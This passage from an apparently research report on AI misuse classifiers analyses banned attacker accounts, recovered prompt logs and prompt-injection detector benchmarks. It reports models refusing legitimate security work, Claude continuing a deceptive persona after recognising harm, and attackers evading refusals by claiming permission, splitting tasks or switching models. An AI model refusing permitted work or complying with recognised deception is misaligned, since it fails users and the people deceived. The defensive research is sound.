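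The competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues analysed are examples of the missing text, since the student defenders who wrote them had no reason to avoid alarming words. The three older models in the study refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, but no requests for log analysis. One would expect this pattern if the models had seen too little benign security work, but it isn't proof, since the study did not examine their training data.

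More recent models still refuse a lot of security work, possibly for a different reason. Saebo and colleagues found that five leading closed models refused every request to demonstrate a software flaw, including all 157 that experts had rated as lower-risk. Refusals this consistent could reflect a deliberate policy, in which case adding benign training examples wouldn't reduce them unless the policy also changed.

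Developers who want to permit legitimate security work can generate near misses, as the SingGuard-NSFA team did, or collect hard negatives like those in the Gemini cyber classifier's training set. However, a model asked to write a harmless question about hacking may produce something like a textbook question. It is less likely to produce an analyst's question with several hundred lines of an attacker's commands pasted underneath.

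Benign examples can come from real traffic. Google DeepMind's researchers used ordinary coding and chat traffic, whereas Anthropic trained its first classifiers on benign requests collected from outside contractors, which intrudes less on users' privacy. A developer who uses traffic can often label all of it benign without reading it. If 100 conversations in a million are malicious, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 10 mislabelled ones, too few to matter much.

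The same shortcut is much riskier for security work. If 5% of the people asking for a certain script are attackers, as in the earlier example, 100,000 such requests would include about 5,000 malicious ones, all labelled benign. The classifier would learn to allow the kinds of requests that attackers and defenders both make. Before using these requests as benign examples, developers need evidence about who sent them. Companies that already verify security professionals are well placed to get it, since they could ask those customers for permission to train on some of their work.

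## What records of real attackers show

AI companies seldom release what banned users wrote, but some publish analyses of it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security researchers have also recovered prompts from computers that attackers used. Developers can use these records to check whether their training examples resemble real misuse, although the records are less likely to include careful attackers.

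### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and investigators. It banned others that year, but Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

They classified it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques used in cyberattacks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as phishing. For each account, the team summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to entries in the catalogue.

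This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. An observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, regardless of how many requests involved it. The figures show how many of these users wanted each kind of help, but not how much of their traffic concerned it.

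| What the user wanted help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a system's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a breached network) | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Far fewer wanted help with lateral movement (moving through a victim's network), which made up 0.7% of all observations, or about 97. A developer who picked training examples at random from this material would get many examples of malware and almost none of lateral movement, even though Guru and colleagues found that the accounts involved in lateral movement posed the greatest risk on average.

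### Why the risk score adds its parts

To compare accounts, Guru and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred.

Security teams traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of the three is zero, the attack can't succeed, so a risk of zero makes sense. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they thought multiplication would discard too much for that purpose.

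They give two examples. In one, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Because the beginner has no malicious intent, multiplication would give a score of zero, even though the model has produced something dangerous. In the other, a user openly builds malware, but there is no known victim. Multiplication would again give zero, even though this is when a company would most want to intervene.

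Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1, and the beginner gets 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for potential harm. The product is 0 and the average is 0.5. The average still gives the case a score above zero, but it doesn't show the reason for the score, because a user with 0.5 on all three parts would get the same result. If a developer used high scores as "malicious" labels for training, the careless beginner would end up in the same class as the criminals. Keeping the three parts separate avoids this. Guru and colleagues also warn that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

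The average risk score was 46.8 for all accounts and 56.4 for the 54 that used Claude for lateral movement. No other technique was as good a sign of high risk. Part of the difference may come from how accounts are scored, since someone moving through a live network is likely to score higher for harm than someone who is still writing code.

### Every observation had a category, but orchestration did not

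Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.27 between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score. Squaring that figure gives about 0.07, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in risk scores. Security teams nonetheless often treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. The number of techniques also differed little by skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

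The account holder with the maximum score of 100 was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. In September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Its activity covered 30 techniques and 13 tactics, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar counts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

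Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to orchestration. The attackers had connected Claude to hacking tools and built software around it, so that it could find weaknesses, break in, move through a network and steal data while deciding for itself what to do next. ATT&CK has an entry for each of those steps but none for an AI system that links them without a human.

Two attackers could each scan a network, exploit a flaw and copy a database. One asks a model for a script at each stage, runs it by hand and returns the next day with the error message. The other gives an agent a list of fifty companies and leaves it to run unattended overnight. Both attackers would have the same ATT&CK entries, so a classifier trained on those entries would have no basis for scoring the second attacker higher.

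All 13,873 observations nevertheless fitted an ATT&CK category. This is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the study's method made a perfect fit likely from the start. The team extracted techniques from its summaries, so the way an attacker connects techniques could never become an observation. Developers who test a taxonomy by counting how many examples fit can run into the same problem.

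Guru and colleagues propose new "cross-cutting" categories that would describe how an attacker combines techniques. An example could then have one label for the technique and another for the degree of autonomy. It would need both because orchestration is not malicious in itself, and many software developers also leave agents to work through a long series of steps overnight.

It is less clear how much weight orchestration deserves. The detailed argument for it depends mostly on one group. Anthropic's later report on individual cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes similar methods among criminals, a lone political hacker and state spies, so autonomy may soon be too common to pick out the most dangerous attackers. The report also treats autonomy and harm as separate matters, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes. This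 evidence suggests that orchestration mainly shows how many victims an attacker can handle at once, so it is a poor substitute for measuring harm.

### Prompts that attackers left behind

Researchers need the prompts themselves to see what people wrote, because ATT&CK codes don't preserve the text. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex save logs of prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses a large collection of these logs. They include logs from people writing malware, people running frauds and other criminal operations, and people looking for vulnerabilities.

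Most of the prompts were in plain language, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding. When a model refused, attackers usually got help by simple means, such as claiming to have permission, posing as security professionals, splitting up the work or switching to a less restricted model. Google Cloud has also seen people pose as security professionals when using Gemini.

Many requests were short and vague. The operator of a bulk-mail system that was sending messages to tens of millions of old addresses sometimes just wrote "u do it", and when something broke, often asked only to find out what was wrong. Another user, who had taken over hundreds of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, asked in Turkish why a login service was returning an error and whether automatic renewal hadn't already been set up. Talos found no direct link between the recovered conversations and the mining software,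 so someone reading only the prompts would have seen a person maintaining a server.

In other logs, the user's purpose became clear only after the model had helped. One person asked for tools to test how well a home network could withstand a flood of traffic. After a few questions, the model wrote the basic tools. The user then began complaining about connection problems with what turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model objected repeatedly from that point on. A classifier reading only the opening messages would have had little evidence of malicious intent. If a developer labelled all of those messages malicious because of how the conversation ended, the classifier would learn to flag people who test their own networks.

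The security research group OALABS obtained a fuller record of a single attacker. Its report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes more than 1,000 sessions found on a hacked server, with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. According to the researchers' account in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker's prompts were often vague and unskilled, and Claude filled in the technical details.

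Those sessions triggered only ten policy-violation warnings, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex, so at most about 1% of the sessions triggered one. Both models were at least a generation old when OALABS published its findings, and newer safeguards might do better. Even at this low rate, a company could still have a good chance of catching the attacker, since a single warning may be enough for it to review an account.

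The same logs show why labeling everything from an attacker's account as malicious can cause errors. The attacker had copied and used a Claude installation from a software developer's hacked server, which came with months of the developer's sessions on website design and other harmless projects. Labeling the whole installation as malicious would mislabel those sessions.

#### Logs that experts couldn't classify

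Even with complete conversations, Talos's researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a user was an attacker. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. One set of files that Talos recovered listed the systems one such programme allowed people to test, the systems it excluded and the reward for each type of flaw. Talos concluded that the user was probably a legitimate security researcher.

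Talos did not conclude whether another user, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, was an attacker or a legitimate security tester. The user's 64 sessions included test spreadsheets and a report bearing a security company's name, which suggest legitimate testing. But the user had also asked for a demonstration of a weakness to be turned into a tool for finding real passwords, and the tool tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

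An analyst at OALABS doubts whether humans can reliably distinguish authorised testing from hacking. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living (Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes the research). If specialists with the full history can't settle some cases, a training set made from these logs will contain uncertain labels, however carefully people read the logs.

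### Harmful operations made of ordinary requests

Companies' reports on individual cases cover fraud and propaganda as well as hacking, and requests of those kinds can be even harder to recognise than hacking requests. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas powered by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to pay to keep talking.

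The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or the charging. The harm lay in what the studio had told its customers in the app's advertising. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude kept playing the character.

A developer would struggle to train a classifier on those 2.36 million messages, because companion apps that are open about using AI produce messages that look the same. As with dual-use requests, more examples wouldn't make the correct label clear, but information about the app might.

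OpenAI's case reports contain many similar requests. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT for components of malware after it refused to write the whole program. OpenAI says that some of these components are "not inherently malicious". *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run fake romances and investment schemes, but also to write staff announcements and track employees' debts. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), Chinese propagandists asked ChatGPT to write short social media comments, edit work reports and help with formatting.

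| Operation | One thing the users asked for | Who else asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware development | Code that uploads files to a chat channel | Software developers |
| Investment and romance scams | Translations of messages between staff | Any company with staff from several countries |
| Covert propaganda | Removing links and arranging text for a spreadsheet | Office workers |
| Buying restricted goods for Russian defence customers | Emails asking suppliers for prices | Purchasing departments |
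| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | The cause of a login error | System administrators |

The purchasing case comes from Anthropic, which called the individual requests "mundane". Each row shows only the most ordinary part of an operation. The scammers in Cambodia, for example, also created images of forged passports, which a classifier is much more likely to recognise.

Internal documents can also reveal an influence operation. The Chinese propagandists asked ChatGPT to polish reports on their plans to build credible fake accounts and avoid detection by social media platforms. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. A developer who collects only propaganda posts will miss this material, which may contain clearer evidence of intent than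 the posts.

Such reports are less reliable about what an operation achieved. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the Russian operators, who had superiors or clients to impress, asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. An investigator who believed their reports would overestimate the harm and might label activity as theirs when it was not.

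### How the records differ from benchmark prompts

Many requests in benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench explicitly name a crime, but most of the attackers in these records had no reason to do so. They wanted a working script or a natural-sounding email, and explaining its purpose would only have made a refusal more likely.

Some attackers did make their intent obvious. A man in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce false political stories called his program "fake_news_3.py". An Iranian malware developer made overtly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. Blunt benchmark prompts therefore resemble some real requests, but a classifier that catches only such requests would have missed the same developer's later ones, which came as a series of web-development tasks.

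The Talos and OALABS logs contain few of the elaborate tricks that competitions and jailbreak datasets encourage developers to expect from attackers. An attacker who gets help by asking plainly doesn't need a coded prompt.

Some real attackers do use elaborate methods. Anthropic describes an AI lab that was trying to copy Claude's abilities by extracting its hidden reasoning. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a much larger scale. This was as systematic as anything in a red-teaming competition, and the lab had the money and staff to do it. Elaborate attacks may therefore matter a great deal among the best-funded attackers, even if they are rare among ordinary criminals.

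These records come from banned accounts, which affects the two findings differently. Banned accounts overrepresent blunt attackers, so if even these users mostly made ordinary requests, attackers who weren't caught probably stated their aims even less often. The records are therefore fairly strong evidence that real attackers seldom write blunt prompts.

Records of real attackers tend to underrepresent elaborate tricks. An attacker whose trick fools the classifier is less likely to be banned, and one careful enough to design such a trick is less likely to leave logs on an open server. The absence of these tricks from the records is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

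The logs give some evidence of how often attackers claim to have permission, which the study of student defenders could not. Talos found such claims common, and the OALABS attacker presented every request as authorised work. Neither group gives a rate that can be compared with the rate among real testers, so it remains unclear how much weight the claim deserves.

### Who is missing

An attacker appears among the 832 accounts only if they used Claude, Anthropic noticed them and was confident enough to ban the account, and the record contained enough detail. Each of these conditions can change the apparent mix of attacks.

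Among the accounts Anthropic caught, about ten times as many were used to write malware as were used for lateral movement. Attackers may want malware ten times as often, but Anthropic's systems may also be better at recognising malware than at recognising someone who asks how to log in to another computer on the same network. If Anthropic were ten times as likely to catch a malware writer, two equally large groups would produce the same figures.

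Changes over time are open to the same doubt. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving on to more dangerous work, and point out that techniques used inside a network became more common while phishing became less common. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could in principle explain the whole rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 to about 1.3, which would also have happened if attackers' behavior had stayed the same and Anthropic had become roughly two and a half times better at finding higher-risk users relative to low-risk ones.

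The recovered logs have a different bias. AI companies' detectors played no part in selecting them, so the logs can include attackers those companies missed. But Talos found its logs because people had accidentally exposed them online, and OALABS got its collection because an attacker left the working files on a hacked server. The logs omit attackers who clean up after themselves and people who use only a chatbot's website, which leaves no such log on their computer.

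Published case reports are filtered further, because their authors choose which cases are worth reading about. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A training set with the same proportions as that report would have too many examples of espionage and too few of petty fraud. The same caution applies to taxonomies built from media reports.

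One company's records also rarely show a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use several models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. A project that looks incomplete or harmless in one company's records may therefore be part of a larger operation spread across several companies' models.

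### Estimating how many attackers nobody caught

A company can't count the attackers it missed, but it can sometimes estimate their number by comparing which attackers two independent detection methods find. Ecologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Anthropic identifies misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp. If a company's own systems found 400 malicious accounts in a year, outsiders reported 100, and 60 accounts were on both lists, then the company's systems did not find 40 of the accounts that outsiders reported.

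The outside reports act as a test of the company's systems. Those systems found 60 of the 100 accounts that outsiders reported, which suggests that they find about 60% of malicious accounts in general. If 400 is 60% of the total, the total is about 667. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by channel A × found by channel B) / found by both

= (400 × 100) / 60 ≈ 667

The two lists together contain 440 different accounts, so about 227 would be on neither. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 570 to 760. The company can also use the estimate to roughly calculate its recall on real attackers, which it can't do from its own flags alone.

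#### When the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that being found through one channel doesn't change an attacker's chance of being found through the other. That is probably false, because careless attackers are easier to find through both channels.

Imagine that the true total is 1,000, half of them careless and half careful:

| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
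| True number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by the company | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| Found by outsiders | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected on both lists | 58.4 | 1.4 | about 60 |

The company would see the same three numbers, 400, 100 and 60, and again estimate 667. The estimate would be wrong by a third, and nearly all the attackers the company failed to count would be careful ones.

Estimating each group separately would solve this problem in theory. The estimate would be 500 for careless attackers (365 × 80 / 58.4) and 500 for careful ones (35 × 20 / 1.4). In practice, the company would find either one or two careful attackers on both lists, so its estimate for that group would be either 700 or 350. The company would also have to know which attackers were careful.

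The formula can instead overestimate the total when the channels specialise. If a company's classifiers mostly find malware while outsiders mostly report scams, few accounts will be on both lists. With only 10 shared accounts, the formula gives 4,000, even if each channel finds most of the attackers in its own area. Separate estimates for malware and scams would be more reliable.

An investigation prompted by an outside report can create a false overlap between the two lists. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a research group, then carried out its own review. If the company entered such a case on both lists, it would count one discovery twice, and the estimate would be too low. An account should count as shared only if each channel found it independently. A quick ban can reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high, because a scammer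 who loses access in the first week may never have a victim to report the scam.

The company also has to match cases correctly. Its list may consist of accounts, while outsiders report people or organisations. The man in Bangladesh, for example, would be 29 accounts on the company's list and one person on the outsiders' list. Missed matches make the estimate too high, and so do innocent users on the company's list. If 40 of the 400 accounts belonged to legitimate security testers, and outsiders had reported none of them, the correct calculation would be 360 × 100 / 60, or 600.

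No adjustment can account for attackers whom neither channel could find. Someone who uses a model for translation and office work, and whose victims never learn that AI was involved, won't affect any of the three numbers. If a company has dealt with specialised channels, poor matching and false accusations, it would usually do better to treat the result as a minimum, both because of these hidden attackers and because careless attackers tend to be on both lists.

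Public reports can't supply the numbers for such an estimate because they describe only a few chosen cases, though they often mention how an investigation began. A company would have to record how it learned of every confirmed case, including those it never publishes, and whether its classifiers had flagged the account before anyone else mentioned it.

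## How classifiers learn the dataset instead of the attack

Few developers can train on records of real attackers, so most combine public datasets, each with its own format and style. Suppose a team takes 10,000 malicious prompts from a game in which players trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and 10,000 benign texts from a company's email archive. A classifier could learn to recognize attacks, or it could learn to flag any text that lacks an email's greeting and signature. Both rules would label every training example correctly, but the second is much easier to learn.

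The usual test wouldn't reveal the difference. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the examples for testing, the attacks among them also come from the game, so a classifier that recognises the source still gets a perfect score. The error would appear after launch, when the classifier lets through an email containing hidden malicious instructions and flags a one-line question about the weather.

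A feature like the email signature is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with malice. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, created almost the same situation with real datasets. They trained each activation probe on one malicious dataset and one benign one, and accuracy on other examples from the same two datasets exceeded 98%. But one of the probes for Llama 3.1 8B caught only 15.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench, two datasets it had not been trained on. A model that only counts words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most pairs of datasets, so telling those datasets apart required no understanding of harm.

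To find out what the probes responded to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts but keep the phrasing, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the share flagged fell to about 17% or less. This may be because the rewording made the prompts resemble the benign training examples, in which case the probes would still be responding to style.

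Combining more datasets makes this shortcut less reliable, but by less than one might expect. In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A program given only the name of a prompt's dataset, which used the malicious share of that dataset as its score, would have an AUC of about 0.97 with the dataset sizes Fomin lists.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

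Fomin used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to measure how much ordinary testing overstates classifier performance. The main classifier was an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It takes the 4,096 activations from the model's last layer at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a score.

For the ordinary test, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the examples at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. Examples from each dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. The leave-one-dataset-out test instead removes a whole dataset from training:

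result for dataset i = metric(classifier trained on every dataset except i, tested on dataset i)

The metric can be accuracy, recall or another measure. Fomin merged Gandalf into Mosscap because both use the same system prompt. That left 17 datasets, and so 17 rounds of training. Fomin then pooled the predictions from all the rounds to calculate one AUC for each model.

| Model | AUC with familiar datasets | AUC with each dataset left out |
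|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. On Llama, the probe scores a benign prompt above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the ordinary test, and in 88 when the prompts come from an unfamiliar source.

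Pooling may exaggerate the drop a little. It compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and one of them might give higher scores to everything. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't involve such comparisons, also fell. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the two situations directly, though with different samples of prompts:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
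|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Guessing would give 50% on Jayavibhav, so the probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing there. On Enron, it wrongly flagged about 17% of ordinary office emails. Its result on SafeGuard barely changed, which could mean that the probe had learned something general or that other datasets in the collection resemble SafeGuard.

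Recall on the purely malicious datasets varied even more. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, whose attacks are hidden in responses from tools, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Recall also depended on the choice of model and token position, which a developer might consider minor details. Recall on InjecAgent fell to 0% when Qwen-3.5-2B replaced Llama. Taking Llama's activations a few tokens later raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. An average over all the datasets is therefore of little use for predicting which new source a classifier will fail on.

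Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop. Mosscap supplies every password-extraction attack in the collection, so leaving it out also removes that type of attack from training. Even a classifier that uses no shortcuts might do badly on Mosscap for that reason.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active for a typical token. These features are easier to interpret than raw activations. For example, one seems to respond to role-play with robots and another to garbled characters.

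A classifier trained on these features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A classifier trained on raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about a prompt's source, but this doesn't prove that a misuse classifier relies on it.

Fomin's retention score tests whether a feature's importance depends on a particular dataset. It compares the feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight each time a dataset is missing, and keeps the worst result:

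retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 when the classifier is trained without Enron, and 0.06 when it is trained without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0, or 0.03, so nearly all of its importance came from Jayavibhav. A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is missing.

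Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the share on Llama ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. A developer who compared only those rates would have taken them for real signs of an attack. One of the six kept just 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out of the training data.

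The score can also mislabel a useful feature as a shortcut. If only Mosscap contains attempts to extract a password, the weight of a feature that detects them will fall sharply without Mosscap. Fomin's method would then classify the feature as a shortcut, even though it detects a real attack. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts on Llama, more than any other dataset.

Fomin then removed all 14 shortcuts. The average AUC on the datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests. The shortcuts may matter little, or so many features may carry traces of a dataset's style that removing 14 makes no difference. The second explanation is plausible because a classifier can easily identify the dataset, but the experiment can't distinguish between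 the two.

### Seven remedies

Machine learning researchers have developed several ways to make a classifier rely less on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma, and measured the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
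| Give each example a weight inversely proportional to its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Use a milder version of that weighting | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to recovering the roughly 8 points that these two models lose. The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks. In InjecAgent, for instance, the attacks arrive in tool responses. That format identifies the dataset, but instructions in a tool response also deserve suspicion.

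Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better versions might do more. In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) made some progress by changing what the probe receives. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe used the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system removed the instruction before answering the user.

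David and Fomin tested the method on nine datasets, leaving each out of training in turn. On Llama, average AUC rose by 3.8 points, and average recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 31% to 51%. Recall on individual datasets still ranged from 30.5% to 94.4%. When they replaced the words "malicious" and "benign" in the instruction with "A" and "B", AUC improved almost as much, by 3.6 points, but recall was 8.4 points lower than with no instruction, a drop that a developer who compared only AUCs would have missed.

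Leave-one-dataset-out testing also doesn't model attackers who adapt. It uses a fixed set of unfamiliar prompts, but a real attacker can see that a prompt failed and write another. A classifier could do well on every left-out dataset and still miss attacks from someone who keeps revising their prompts.

### Released detectors and the form of the text

Finished products have the same problem. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents that use tools, the first for tasks such as banking and travel and the second for customer service. For each benchmark, Liu set the detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and measured recall:

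| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's public training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The 95.1% recall in the table covers only BIPIA attacks that don't appear in that data, and including the ones that do raised recall only to 97.9%. PIGuard detected most of the unseen attacks because they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables as those in the training data.

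The τ-bench test helps separate the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of the form of the text around it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used there, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing a familiar attack and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine unfamiliar ones. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but if familiar wording were what mattered, PIGuard should have done clearly better on the 53. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Its training data included other tool responses with hidden instructions, though Liu found no overlap between that data and the benchmarks.

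False alarms also depended on the form of the text. ProtectAI Guard v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails at its default threshold, but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. Deleting the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its recall.

Developers often respond to false alarms by adding hard negatives to the training data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that this can teach a detector to recognise the developers' own hard negatives. The added examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in a similar way, but many false alarms remained on security-related prompts from public sources. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

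One detector in that study had an F1 above 0.98 on an ordinary test but wrongly flagged about a third of the prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on live traffic would probably be lower. They did not test whether hard negatives from the same public sources would help, which seems the obvious next step.

### How instructions change a judge's results

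A general model that acts as a judge needs no training on labelled attacks, so it might seem to avoid these problems. But its results depend heavily on how a developer words the instructions. Besides the three versions described earlier, Fomin tried asking Llama 3.1 8B to act as a security analyst, using the same prompts. The last column of the table divides recall by the false positive rate, which gives the likelihood ratio of a flag:

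| Instructions | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% | 8 |
| Name the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% | 47 |
| Give three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 13 |
| Act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 5 |

The "security analyst" version has by far the highest recall, but its flags are the weakest evidence of an attack because it also flagged 40.6% of the ordinary requests in one benign dataset and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Fomin also asked the judge to reason before answering, but on every attack it ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

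These four versions are hard to rank because each gives only a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust. Operators who can see the model's probabilities can avoid this problem. Liu used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as a score, so the judges could run at the same 1% false positive rate as the other detectors.

A threshold doesn't make up for instructions that leave out a type of attack, though. Liu's instructions were to check whether a tool's output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. On BIPIA, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% to 69% of the code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so it is unclear how much of this difference the instructions caused.

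A developer who tries several wordings and reports the best result is fitting the judge to the test data, much as training would. The reported result should come from datasets that the developer did not use to choose the wording.

### Confidence when the type of attack changes

Operators sometimes treat a low score as evidence that an input is safe. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether that trust is justified when attacks change. For each of three prompt-injection detectors, Biswas set a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of input. The table shows the share of attacks missed:

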